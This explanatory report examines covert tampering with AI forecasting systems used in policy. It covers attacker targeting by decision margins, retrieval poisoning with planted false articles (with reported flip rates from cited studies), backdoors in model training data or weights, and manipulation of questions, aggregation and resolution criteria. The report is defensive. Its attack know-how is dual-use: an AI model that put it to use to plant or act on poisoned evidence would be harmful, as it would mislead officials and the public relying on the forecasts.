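# Securing AI forecasting systems that inform high-stakes policy against covert tampering

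## How AI forecasts reach policy decisions, and what covert tampering is

An AI forecasting system takes a question about the future, gathers relevant information and returns a probability. A foreign ministry might ask how likely a ceasefire is to last until March, and how likely it is to last if the ministry lifts sanctions. Many of these systems use a program to guide a large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, through a long piece of research. Others are statistical models that find patterns in records of past conflicts. Ministries and international bodies have begun to consult such systems. A probability that reaches an official can change what a government does, so other people have a reason to interfere with it.

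The forecasting pipeline runs from the question and the inputs, through the model and the step that combines several forecasts, to the number a decision-maker sees. An intruder can tamper with any part of it.

### One question, from start to finish

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes asking a commercial system from the company FutureSearch about a project, started by philanthropists, to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. To make the question precise, he asked how likely it was that the US rate of colds would fall by half by 2040. Within two minutes the system had launched three subagents (helpers that each pursue part of the research) and read 16 websites. After five minutes it returned 7%, with 212 sources, at a cost of $8. According to its written explanation, several things would all have to go right. More than 200 viruses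 cause colds, the project's timetable left little room for trials and approval, and few people may bother with a regular nasal spray against a mild illness. The US also does not routinely count colds, so even a real halving might be hard to prove.

A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster, meaning someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, gave 5–10%, depending on how one read the ambiguous wording. The agreement is only mildly reassuring because all three could draw on much the same published material.

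The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes another leading system, built by the company Cassi AI. The system breaks the question into sub-questions, writes search queries, fetches recent documents (retrieval), and discards those that are outdated or irrelevant. Several models make forecasts from the remaining documents, and another language model reviews their reasoning and settles on one probability. Combining several forecasts into one is called aggregation. Simpler systems do this by taking the average or median.

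Somebody then writes the number into a briefing, which may reduce 212 sources and a handful of disagreeing models to "about 7%". De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, argues that decision-makers struggle to use a lone probability because they need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so. (De Neufville works with Preseen, which sells such explanations.) Explanations also matter for security, because a reader given only a number has nothing to check.

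Policy decisions also tend to require a forecast for each option. A minister choosing between sanctions and talks, for example, wants to know the chance of war under each. These are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if someone takes a particular option or a particular event occurs. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such questions among the field's remaining challenges, and gives the example of how a Democratic election win would affect the chances of a stock market crash. Once the minister picks sanctions, nobody can observe what talks would have led to, so nobody can score the forecast for talks.

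### How forecasters keep score

A resolved question is one whose answer is now known. The usual way to score a forecast on it is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. Suppose a pipeline answers three questions:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
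|---|---|---|---|
| Will the ceasefire last until March? | 0.9 | Yes (1) | 0.01 |
| Will the central bank cut rates? | 0.3 | No (0) | 0.09 |
| Will parliament pass the budget? | 0.6 | No (0) | 0.36 |

The average is about 0.15. Someone who answered 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated pipeline gives each of 100 events a 20% chance, about 20 of them should happen. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still useless, for instance by giving every country the average risk of a coup, so contests rank forecasters by the Brier score or a similar measure.

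Squaring the error helps an attacker because a small shift in a forecast adds little to its expected score. If the true chance of an event is *t*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of *t*(1 − *t*) + (*p* − *t*)², where lower is better. If an attacker moves a forecast from the true chance of 30% to 40%, the expected score rises only from 0.21 to 0.22. The altered forecast scores worse than the honest one if the event doesn't happen (0.16 against 0.09) but better if it does (0.36 against 0.49). A ten-point shift could easily change a decision, but it is hard to detect from the score on any single question.

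### How good AI forecasters are now

In October 2025, GPT-4.5 was the best language model on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's running contest between AI systems and people. Its Brier score was 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, which projected that language models would match superforecasters in late 2026. Shifting every forecast by ten percentage points would have worsened an otherwise unbiased forecaster's score by about half the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters.

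The models matched superforecasters sooner. By July 2026, several systems, led by Cassi's and including others from xAI and Google DeepMind, were so close to superforecasters in accuracy that the Forecasting Research Institute could not statistically distinguish them. For Cassi the p-value was 0.41, so the data gave no real reason to doubt that the two were equally accurate. ForecastBench's questions are about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows, so no model can have seen the answers in training, as the research group Epoch AI notes. Some questions come from data series such as share prices and conflict counts. The rest come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and on those Cassi's system became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

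Live questions matter because several earlier papers claimed that AI had beaten superforecasters on questions that had already resolved. In its review *AI forecasting in 2026*, the forecasting platform Metaculus says it distrusts such results as proof that AI matches superforecasters, because information about the answer so often leaks into the test.

Good Judgment, a company that sells the work of superforecasters and so has a stake in the matter, criticizes the July result in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although teams do better. The institute concedes that the old baseline is a weakness. Good Judgment also suspects that entrants copied market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants the current price on market questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line*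 (Dominus, 2026) found that as of 11 August 2026 no entrant had beaten the price it was shown, after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecaster median had not beaten the market price either, so the finding doesn't show that humans forecast better. It matters to defenders because a pipeline that relies on a public price is affected by whatever moves that price, and many questions a ministry cares about have no market.

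Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline by comparing a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots each season. A score of zero means a draw, and a negative score means the humans won. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on 1 December that the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. The last two scores are too close to zero to show which team was better. Four of the ten professionals still outranked every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten, so AI forecasters vary widely in quality.

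On 20 August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, an open tournament on a wide range of world events, though de Neufville compares such standings to exhibition matches. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI won the seasonal cup for the first time in September. On short-range questions with clear answers, the best AI systems now match skilled people, at a few dollars a question. Officials have good reason to use them, and it is harder than it was a year ago to dismiss a surprising forecast as a machine error.

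### Who in government uses them

The best public evidence that AI forecasts reach policymakers concerns conflict. The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign ministry and UN agencies use CAST, a model from the non-profit ACLED that predicts organised political violence up to six months ahead, and that the UN Development Programme and the EU's diplomatic service have adopted VIEWS, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo. It also reports that researchers at the University of the German Armed Forces in Munich are building a "prediction hub" for the German defence ministry that will draw partly on imagery. CAST uses counts of past violence and indicators such as infant mortality, so tampering with it would differ from tampering with a language model that searches the news. Corrado Scognamillo of the UN Development Programme told The Economist that his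 team finds only three public models useful, CAST and VIEWS among them, and only where fighting has already begun.

Less is documented about language-model pipelines. The Economist describes Integrated Strategic Forecasting (ISF), from the American think-tank RAND, as an AI forecasting system finished in February 2026. The Economist asked it about Iran, and it gave a 20% chance of regime collapse or replacement by the end of the year. A joint write-up by RAND and Metaculus describes ISF as a way of combining scenario planning with crowdsourced forecasting. Experts split scenarios into drivers and signals, turn the signals into precise questions, and feed the crowd's probabilities back into the scenarios. RAND may have automated the method later, but the accounts differ, so anyone who commissions an ISF forecast should ask which steps people carry out and which a model does. Anthony Vassalo,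 who leads RAND's work on prediction technology, told The Economist that people customarily vet the inputs and outputs of forecasts that government agencies commission. The Iran forecast had no such check.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, the crowd-forecasting programme that did the work on the ISF method, has closed, leaving a read-only archive of 298 scored questions from 3,433 forecasters. Its predecessor, INFER, listed the US intelligence community and the Departments of Defense and State among those it supported. This is evidence of official US interest in human crowd forecasts, but only weak evidence of interest in AI forecasts.

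Some other documents describe hopes rather than current practice. *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), by the Washington think-tank SCSP, urges American and British security bodies to bring their separate warning models together. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, advise US intelligence analysts to add forecasting to their existing methods without replacing them. In Britain, Kanders (2026), in *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?*, reports pilots of an AI tool called Policy Atlas, with 40 users at the Department of Health and Social Care, but the tool finds and summarises evidence and does not forecast. United Nations University's *From Black Box to Watchtower* claims more broadly that AI already shapes how governments assess threats, often through unexplained probabilities.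 That may well be right, but few cases are documented.

One reason for the gap may be that departments themselves do not know how much they use AI. The UK Ministry of Defence keeps no central record of AI use in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify AI output, according to its response to a freedom of information request (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). Without such a record, a ministry would have trouble working out which papers a corrupted forecast had reached.

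### What counts as covert tampering

Covert tampering is deliberately changing a forecasting system, or the information it uses, to shift a decision without anyone noticing. The resulting error can be any size. Many things that make forecasts worse are not covert tampering, because they are not both deliberate and concealed.

Honest error is the most common reason a forecast goes wrong. De Neufville observes that AI agents cannot always open web pages that people can read. A forecasting pipeline may therefore miss an important report. Users can allow for a known bias. Good Judgment recounts that when the Financial Times tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions, the system wrote in its rationale for one meeting that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A reader who knows this can discount the forecast accordingly. Open sabotage, such as knocking the news feed offline,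 does visible damage, so officials know to decide without the forecast, whereas covert tampering leaves a believable number in place.

If an AI system forecasts 40% when it should have forecast 30%, nobody can tell from that forecast alone whether the system missed a report or an attacker tampered with it. But there is no particular reason for honest mistakes to favour one policy, and they occur as readily on trivial questions as on important ones. An attacker cares about a few decisions, pushes them in a chosen direction, and may change method when the defender does.

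Disinformation is a borderline case. Jack Rooney, who runs an intelligence firm in Dubai, told The Economist that disinformation campaigns are making social media less reliable for prediction. A campaign that targets voters and happens to mislead a forecasting model is not covert tampering in this sense, because nobody meant to move the forecast. It may still harm the decision just as much, and some of the same defences will help.

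Tampering can enter a pipeline in four places. The documents are the most exposed, because retrieval pulls in material from the open web, where an attacker can publish without breaking into anything.

Measurements are the event counts, satellite images and official statistics that a pipeline treats as fact. ACLED pays some 150 researchers to track political violence, and their data feed CAST. ForecastBench builds questions from the same data, so a false entry could in principle distort both a forecast and the record later used to score it.

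An attacker who can alter the model's training data or its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, could install a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs. The model could then forecast well on every test question but badly on one country or one type of decision.

The last place where tampering can happen is aggregation. In a design like Cassi's, a single language model combines several forecasts into the final one, and whoever controls that step can change the result without altering any of the individual forecasts. If the system takes a plain average instead, an attacker could change the result by quietly dropping one forecast or giving another more weight.

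## Working out what an attacker would need to change

Defenders can save effort by first listing the decisions that depend on the forecasts and working backwards from them. If they try to secure every entry point instead, they could spend years protecting the wrong forecasts. For each decision, they can find the probability at which officials would change their minds and measure how far the forecast is from it. They can then work out who could move the forecast that far and what resources that would take.

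The list should contain decisions rather than forecasts because one forecast may inform several decisions. A forecast of whether an outbreak will reach the capital might affect hospital staffing, border checks and vaccine orders, and officials may act on each at a different probability.

### Finding the threshold

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for when to act on a probability. Suppose that protecting a town costs *C*, and that protection avoids a loss of *L* if disaster strikes. Acting costs *C* whatever happens. Doing nothing costs *L* with probability *p*, or *pL* on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

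*p* > *C* / *L*

If an evacuation costs 10 million and would avoid a loss of 100 million, it is justified when the probability of that loss is above 0.10. A forecast of 0.12 is therefore enough to evacuate. If an attacker lowers the forecast to 0.09, officials cancel the evacuation, saving 10 million but exposing the town to an expected loss of 12 million. The attacker could also leave the forecast alone and inflate the cost estimate to 13 million. This raises the threshold to 0.13, so a forecast of 0.12 no longer justifies evacuating.

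Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, treats a ratio of one-tenth as typical for users of weather warnings, but real thresholds often differ from the simple ratio. Roulston and Smith (2004) modelled people who stop obeying warnings after too many false alarms, and found that it can be better to wait for a higher probability. Fear of a catastrophe has the opposite effect. In Stephenson's worked example of a rare hazard, a user who wants the lowest average loss should accept false alarms on about 8% of uneventful days, whereas one who wants to limit the worst losses should act at a lower probability and accept about 23%. A defender should therefore ask officials what probability would change their minds and compare the answers with their past decisions. Officials who have never thought of a number can usually say whether they would act at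 5%, 10% or 20%.

Some thresholds are public. CERF, the UN's emergency relief fund, releases money for floods on Nigeria's Benue River when the European model GloFAS predicts a flow of at least 3,132 cubic metres a second at one site, or when Google's flood forecasts predict at least 1,195 at another. The scheme released $7 million, including $2 million from a Nigerian fund, after a forecast crossed the threshold on 8 September 2025, according to Anticipation Hub (2025). A scheme in the Philippines released $6 million within two minutes of a typhoon alert. Such schemes released almost $120 million in 54 countries in 2025, according to the Climate Centre's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025*.

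Fixed thresholds allow aid to be released before a flood arrives, but an attacker who knows them also knows exactly how far to move a forecast. In Nigeria, either of two forecasts can trigger a payment, so an attacker needs to corrupt only one to cause a false payment but must suppress both to block a genuine one. In Haiti, the fund's storm forecast must show both heavy rain and high winds, so blocking a payment is easier because an attacker needs to suppress only one of them. Haiti also has a separate trigger based on observed weather, which limits the damage if the forecasts are wrong.

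### Measuring the decision margin

The decision margin is how far a forecast would have to move to change the decision. For the evacuation it is 0.02, the gap between 0.12 and 0.10. When officials compare options, the margin is the gap between the best and second-best options.

Take a health ministry that must choose between two measures, A and B, to contain an outbreak. They cost the same, and the ministry can carry out only one. Someone has tampered with the forecast for A:

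| Measure | True chance of containing the outbreak | Forecast the ministry sees |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The ministry picks B, so its probability of success is 0.04 lower than it would have been with A. If containing the outbreak is worth 1 billion, the mistake costs 40 million on average. The forecast for B was correct, and because the ministry never tries A, it will have no outcome to compare with the 0.55 forecast for A.

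The attacker lowered the forecast for A by 0.07, but anything over 0.04 would have worked. Raising the forecast for B by more than 0.04 would also have worked. Lowering A and raising B by slightly more than 0.02 each would have had the same effect and been harder to notice. An attacker who cannot see the forecasts has to guess the margin and will probably overshoot. If A cost 20 million more than B, it would need an advantage of 0.02 to justify the extra cost, so the margin would shrink from 0.04 to 0.02.

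A margin this small may be smaller than the pipeline's own noise. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, ran the same forecaster twice without any attack, changing only the random seed, and its forecasts differed by 0.06 on average. A ministry with a pipeline that noisy would be choosing between A and B almost at random. Lu and Zhang used small open models, so a better pipeline may vary less. The ministry can check by asking its own pipeline the same question twenty times. Averaging those runs will remove much of the random variation, but not a bias that affects every run.

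A margin calculated from the latest forecast can mislead, because the attacker may already have moved that forecast. If the attacker had pushed A down to 0.30, B would have appeared to lead by 0.28, and the decision would not have looked close. It is safer to estimate margins beforehand, from older forecasts or from an independent pipeline that shares as few sources, models and staff as possible with the first.

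### Who could move the forecast that far

The simplest attack requires only somewhere to publish a false news article. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested an attacker who writes one such article, knowing the question but nothing about the forecasting system. When Zhang and Stadie gave the model the article, it reversed 74–82% of the forecasts that had initially disagreed with the article. They also rebuilt two leading forecasting systems and let them search a news archive that contained the article. On political questions, those systems reversed 63% and 74% of such forecasts. A real attacker would still have to get the article into whatever the system searches.

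Average accuracy barely changed under this attack because the direction the attacker chose was sometimes right. A ministry that monitored only average accuracy could miss the attack.

Lu and Zhang found that one article per question shifted their small models' forecasts by 0.13 on average, about three times the ministry's margin, and ten articles shifted them by 0.27. They say a shift of 0.2 would be valuable to someone trying to influence policy. A shift of 0.05 would be enough to influence the health ministry.

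Other attackers need more access. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) lists states, their proxies, insiders, business rivals, criminals and lone amateurs among those who might corrupt an AI system's data. Defenders rarely know which of these they face, but they can find out who has access to what, so sorting attackers by access is more useful. Most of the costs below are rough judgements.

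| Access | Likely motive | Cost to the attacker | Decisions within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can publish online | A lobbyist, trader or foreign state favours one option | Very low: an article, or a few websites | Those with small margins and questions that outsiders can guess |
| Can touch a sensor | Someone gains from a particular reading, as in the suspected tampering with a Paris weather sensor | Low, but somebody must reach the site | Those that depend on one reading near a threshold |
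| Can reach training data | A state wants lasting influence on a topic | Low to plant material, high to get a predictable effect | Recurring decisions on the same topic; poor for a single urgent one |
| Can alter the model's weights | A state or a corrupt supplier wants control over many forecasts | High: a break-in or a compromised developer | Almost any, including those with wide margins |
| Can edit the aggregation code | A contractor or administrator takes a bribe or favours one option | Low for someone who already has access | Almost any, though changing only the weights in an average keeps the result between the highest and lowest forecasts |
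| Can edit the question | An official or adviser prefers one option | Almost nothing | Those where a deadline or definition affects the options differently |
| Works inside | Grievance, money, coercion or conviction | Little money, but a risk of prison | Almost any, with knowledge of the thresholds and margins |

Moving a chosen forecast by a chosen amount is harder than the attacks behind the low costs in the training-data row. Hershkovitz reports that researchers showed they could poison 0.01% of a dataset for about $60, and that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters. Crude bias would also be easy to catch. IAPS's *AI Integrity* ranks a general political slant as the least worrying way to subvert a model because standard tests find it fairly easily. A backdoor that affected forecasts for only one disease would be harder to find.

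According to Hershkovitz, aggrieved insiders tend to cause conspicuous damage, while those recruited by a foreign service or a rival plant subtle, lasting faults. Recruited insiders are the greater danger here. They may also know that A leads by only 0.04, and so avoid making a larger change than they need.

### Changing the question

An attacker can also change the forecasting question without touching the rest of the pipeline. Suppose the ministry defines containment as fewer than ten new cases a week by 30 June, and that A works more slowly than B. Someone changes the deadline to 31 May. The forecast chance that A meets it drops to 0.55, while B's stays at 0.58. Both forecasts are correct for the altered question, so an auditor could check every document, the model and the aggregation code without finding a fault.

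An attacker could also target the resolution criteria, the rules that decide which answer counts as correct. Betting markets show this best because so much money depends on the exact wording of the criteria. In November 2025, users of the betting site Polymarket wagered on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 15* records that the answer would be yes if any part of one intersection appeared in red on a map published by ISW, a Washington think-tank. Any later loss of control would not count, so a false marking on the map needed to last only until the market settled.

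Someone altered the map that night, and the change was gone by morning. By then Polymarket had paid the winners, some of whom stood to make as much as 33,000%, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. ISW (2025) confirmed an unauthorised edit without naming a culprit or mentioning the bets. It then removed a researcher's name from its website, and an unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that the researcher had lost their job. The motive remains unproven, but under the market's wording, anyone who could edit that one map could decide the outcome of a $1.3 million market.

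An attacker can also learn from a question's wording which fact to target. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a reporter at the Times of Israel, wrote a short item about an Iranian missile that had hit open ground and hurt nobody. Bettors threatened him, and one message gave him 90 minutes to "update the lie" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Although his report that the warhead had reached the ground hardly mattered to the war, it mattered enormously to the bettors because more than $14 million had been bet on a question that excluded intercepted missiles (Techdirt, 2026).

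An attacker could also target whoever rules on disputes. ForkLog reports that in March 2025 a large holder of the tokens used to vote on disputed Polymarket results cast 5 million of them through three accounts, a quarter of the total. The votes helped settle on a false answer to a $7 million question about a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States. A ministry that scored its forecasts against such a result would mark down an honest forecaster.

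Vague wording causes disputes even without an attacker. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes traders disagreeing over whether opening a platform to a few testers counts as going "live". *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes instructions for an AI agent that checks draft questions for undefined terms, unclear dates and inexact cutoffs. The agent also considers whether ten people who read the question and its source would broadly agree on the outcome.

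Those checks are worth running, but the 31 May deadline would pass all of them because it is clear. Catching it requires someone with no stake in A or B to set the definition before anyone sees a forecast and to approve any later change. The ministry should also run the forecasts with two or three reasonable deadlines. If A wins under one deadline and B wins under another, the minister needs to know that, even if there has been no tampering.

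Wording also matters if a language model turns the probabilities into advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same odds, phrased as either a chance of success or a chance of failure. The recommendation changed between yes, no and uncertain in 32.4% of cases, but reversed between yes and no in only 0.6%. The scenarios concerned personal choices, such as medical treatment and investments, so the rates may differ for government briefings. Still, an attacker could make option A look worse, without changing any probability, by describing it as having a 38% chance of failure and option B as having a 58% chance of success. Putting every probability into one standard form takes almost no effort, and in a follow-up test it cut the share of recommendations that changed from 34.2% to 6.7%.

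### Which decisions to protect first

Close decisions are attractive targets because a small shift in the forecast can change the outcome and is easily mistaken for ordinary noise. Attackers also benefit when they can predict the question, since this gives them time to prepare. The attacker in Zhang and Stadie's experiments had to know the question and publish before the forecast date. A central bank's calendar or a yearly flood scheme gives months of notice. A ministry can keep its exact wording and timing private, which helps a little, but during an outbreak anyone following the news could guess that it is weighing A against B.

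The decisions that are easiest to flip are not always the ones that do most harm. If a forecast is honest, the average loss from flipping the decision is the margin multiplied by the stake, meaning the loss that the right choice could avoid. Here are four imaginary decisions for the health ministry:

| Decision | Stake | Margin | Average loss if an attacker flips it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew a leaflet campaign | 5 million | 0.01 | 50,000 |
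| Stockpile antiviral drugs | 200 million | 0.10 | 20 million |
| Choose between A and B | 1 billion | 0.04 | 40 million |
| Close the border | 5 billion | 0.30 | 1.5 billion |

The leaflet decision is the easiest to flip, but it hardly matters. A single article that moved forecasts by 0.13 would also be enough to flip the antiviral decision and the choice between A and B, so the ministry should protect the documents behind those two first. An average false article would not flip the border decision, but anyone who can edit the question or the aggregation code easily could, so the ministry should limit who can do that and require a second person to approve changes. The border decision also needs some protection from false news, because some attacks move forecasts much further than the average. In one of Lu and Zhang's examples, five false articles raised the forecast probability that the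 cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent from 0.15 to 0.95.

Multiplying margin by stake gives only a first ranking, because it leaves out what the attacker would gain. If the company that supplies B would earn 300 million from the contract, it has a far stronger reason to interfere than you would guess from the ministry's average loss of 40 million. Decisions that are hard to reverse, or that take effect before a person has reviewed the forecast, should also move up the list. The ministry should update the ranking whenever a forecast moves towards its threshold, because a smaller change to the forecast could then flip the decision.

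## Protecting the news and documents the system reads

Someone who wants the health ministry to choose measure B can try to plant a false story in the news that its forecasting system reads. This takes only a small budget, because news crawlers collect articles from tens of thousands of websites without vetting them, and commercial search services also index paid press-release wires. False stories fool people too. Zhang and Stadie cite a September 2021 case in which somebody used the wire service GlobeNewswire to announce a false partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin. Litecoin's price rose about 30% before Walmart denied the story.

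Retrieval poisoning means planting false or slanted material where a system will retrieve it. Some campaigns already target AI systems. *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026) describes how the Israel-backed Hanover Institute published 124 reports on Gaza, genocide and antisemitism, using technology designed to make ChatGPT and similar tools cite them. According to *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026), a television programme invented a fitness tracker, the "Apollo-9", in March 2026 and spread fake reviews of it online to demonstrate the danger. The same methods could be used to manipulate a forecast, although neither case attempted this.

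A planted article has to clear two hurdles. The search must return it, and the model must then act on it.

### What a model does with a false article

Lu and Zhang built three forecasting systems on small open models and gave them 500 resolved yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench and an archive of 17.4 million news articles. For each question, a system could read only articles that a crawler had collected in the 60 days before the forecast date, so it could not look up the answer. The system wrote search queries, rated each article's relevance from 1 to 6, summarised the most relevant ones and took the median of five forecasts.

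They then added false articles to the archive. One article per question moved 56% of the targeted forecasts to the other side of 0.5. Five articles moved 69–73%, depending on the forecaster, and ten moved 89%. For the best of the three forecasters, five articles worsened the Brier score from 0.18 to 0.37, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time.

Some of those flips would have happened without the false content. About 12% of forecasts flipped when Lu and Zhang simply reran one forecaster, and five balanced articles on the same topic flipped 17–32%. After subtracting the effect of the balanced articles, they attribute 41–54 percentage points to the false content.

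A ministry would be unlikely to use forecasters this weak. Even without an attack, all three did worse than giving every question a 15% chance, the share that turned out to be "yes". Zhang and Stadie's results are more relevant because they tested five much stronger models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. They used 183 questions about share prices and 308 from prediction markets about sports, politics and economic releases. In one set of tests, they gave the model a false article directly, along with four genuine passages. Among forecasts that had originally disagreed with the false article, the models reversed 82% of those on share prices and 74% of those on prediction-market questions. The share-price rate ranged from 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 97% for Grok 4.20.

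Zhang and Stadie tested whether any new article would have had this effect by putting a genuine article that the system had not yet seen in the same position. The genuine article changed 22% of decisions on share prices and 17% on prediction markets, compared with 64% and 52% for the false article. About a third of the effect therefore came from adding a new document, and the rest from the invented claim.

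The models could not reliably tell real news from fabricated news. When Zhang and Stadie showed them one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated, the models flagged 98% of the false articles but also 46% of the genuine ones. A model's training data doesn't cover later events, so real and invented news about those events are equally new to it. The models did pick up some signs of fabrication. They found the false passage 94% of the time when told that exactly one of five was false, but a real forecaster would not have that information.

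Flagging weak evidence also did not always change the forecast. The AIA Forecaster, from the investment firm Bridgewater's AIA Labs, has ten agents research a question and a supervisor model review their forecasts. When Zhang and Stadie attacked a rebuilt version, the supervisor flagged in 29% of attacked runs that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But it could overrule the agents' average only when its confidence was high, and it did so in just 10 of 300 runs. Zhang and Stadie suggest a rule that gives less weight to events with a single source, but they did not test the rule.

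Contradictory evidence also does not make the models' forecasts more cautious. Zhang and Stadie gave models two false articles that pointed in opposite directions. Most of the 614 written explanations mentioned the conflict, but none hedged on the direction, and the models gave confident numbers. A ministry therefore cannot count on seeing an uncertain forecast when somebody has planted conflicting stories.

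The publisher's name made almost no difference to Lu and Zhang's forecaster. The same false articles moved forecasts by 0.215 when labelled as coming from major wire services and by 0.212 when labelled as coming from obscure websites. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) reports that a source's authority did affect how often research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, endorsed a false conclusion. On average, one misleading document raised the share of reports that did so from 0% to 54.7%. The results may differ because Lu and Zhang's system reduced each article to bullet points before forecasting, which may have removed the publisher's name. Either way, relying on the model to discount articles from bad sources would be unwise.

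### Better search finds more false articles

In another set of tests, Zhang and Stadie added the false article to an archive and let each system search for itself. Systems that searched in a simple way seldom found it. On share-price questions, four of the five simple systems retrieved it in 2–4% of runs and the fifth in 15%. The rebuilt versions of the AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system retrieved it in 88% and 90% of runs on those questions, and in 98% and 97% on political questions. These two systems search a subject many times from different angles, which makes them good forecasters but also means they find nearly everything an attacker publishes.

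Reading more passages diluted the false article's influence. Each AIA agent read about 22 passages, compared with five for a simple system. After receiving the article, the AIA Forecaster reversed 54% of the share-price forecasts that had contradicted it, while simple systems running the same models reversed 80%. But when Zhang and Stadie ran the AIA Forecaster on Grok 4.20, it reversed 96%. Defenders should therefore test the exact model they use, because a robust design may not compensate for a model that is easily misled.

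The retrieval rate may be lower than 90% on the live web, because Zhang and Stadie's archives held only 3,000 to 4,500 passages. They could not test on the live web without planting false financial news there. But Lu and Zhang's search retrieved 84% of planted articles from a far larger archive. Plentiful genuine coverage seems to offer better protection than a large archive, and questions about little-covered countries lack that protection. When a question asked whether a price would pass a certain level, Zhang and Stadie's simple system found the false article in only 5% of runs because so many real price reports ranked above it.

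Stricter relevance filtering seems to have made forecasts more vulnerable to planted articles in Lu and Zhang's tests. Their models gave planted articles an average relevance of 5.8 out of 6, compared with 3.4 for genuine ones, because the planted articles were written for the question being forecast. A forecaster that kept up to ten documents ended up with about four planted ones, while a stricter forecaster that kept at most five still ended up with nearly four. The stricter forecaster's forecasts moved by 0.22, compared with 0.18 for the looser one, after subtracting the effect of balanced articles. The two forecasters also had different instructions, so the filter may not explain the whole gap.

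Keeping the question secret also gives only partial protection. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that research agents repeatedly return to the same pages on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, which the public can edit. An attacker who added a short text to one popular page could influence answers to many questions without knowing their exact wording. The tests covered topics such as investments and antivirus software. A ministry can list the pages its system cites most often and exclude those that anyone can edit.

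### Why average accuracy hides the damage

Before the attack, the models in Zhang and Stadie's tests predicted the direction of share prices correctly 48% of the time. After it, they were right 52% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance. The damage appears when the questions are split by whether the false article pointed the right way:

| Direction of the false article | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
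|---|---|---|---|
| Turned out wrong | 87 | 50% | 15% |
| Turned out right | 96 | 46% | 86% |
| All questions | 183 | 48% | 52% |

The attacker had to choose a direction before knowing the outcome, and was right about half the time. The models followed the attacker, so they were right about half the time too. Their accuracy had been about the same beforehand, so the forecasts the attack made wrong were offset by those it made right.

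They would not always cancel. If the attacker had been right on only 30% of the questions, the same rates would have given an average accuracy of about 36%, an obvious fall. This explains why Lu and Zhang saw such a large change in the Brier score. Most of their questions resolved "no", so false articles pushing the best forecaster towards "yes" worsened its score from 0.18 to 0.43, while equally false articles pushing it towards "no" slightly improved its score, to 0.177.

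Someone attacking a ministry's forecasting system would probably tamper with only a few forecasts. If accuracy fell from 50% to 15% on 3 forecasts in every 100, the overall average would drop by only about one percentage point. The defender might not notice such a small drop, and therefore needs to catch planted material before it affects a forecast.

### Verified sources

The easiest defence is to let the system read only publishers on an approved list. Lu and Zhang allowed only the 2,000 publishers that appeared most often in their archive. This stopped all false articles from obscure websites, and the forecaster's ordinary Brier score stayed about the same (0.248 with the list, 0.250 without it).

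But the list filtered articles only by the publisher's name attached to them, which an attacker can fake. When Lu and Zhang relabelled the false articles with names from the list, the attack worked as well as before. So the system has to verify where an article came from. It can fetch the article from the publisher's own website, or use a signed feed, which carries a cryptographic signature that only the publisher can produce. Ordinary software should do this check, since the model may ignore an article's source.

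Verifying who published a story does not establish that the story is true. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes an Iranian operation that invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the US-Iran conflict to real publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 of their articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Those articles would all have passed a check on their origin, as would a false press release on a paid wire that the system accepts as a source.

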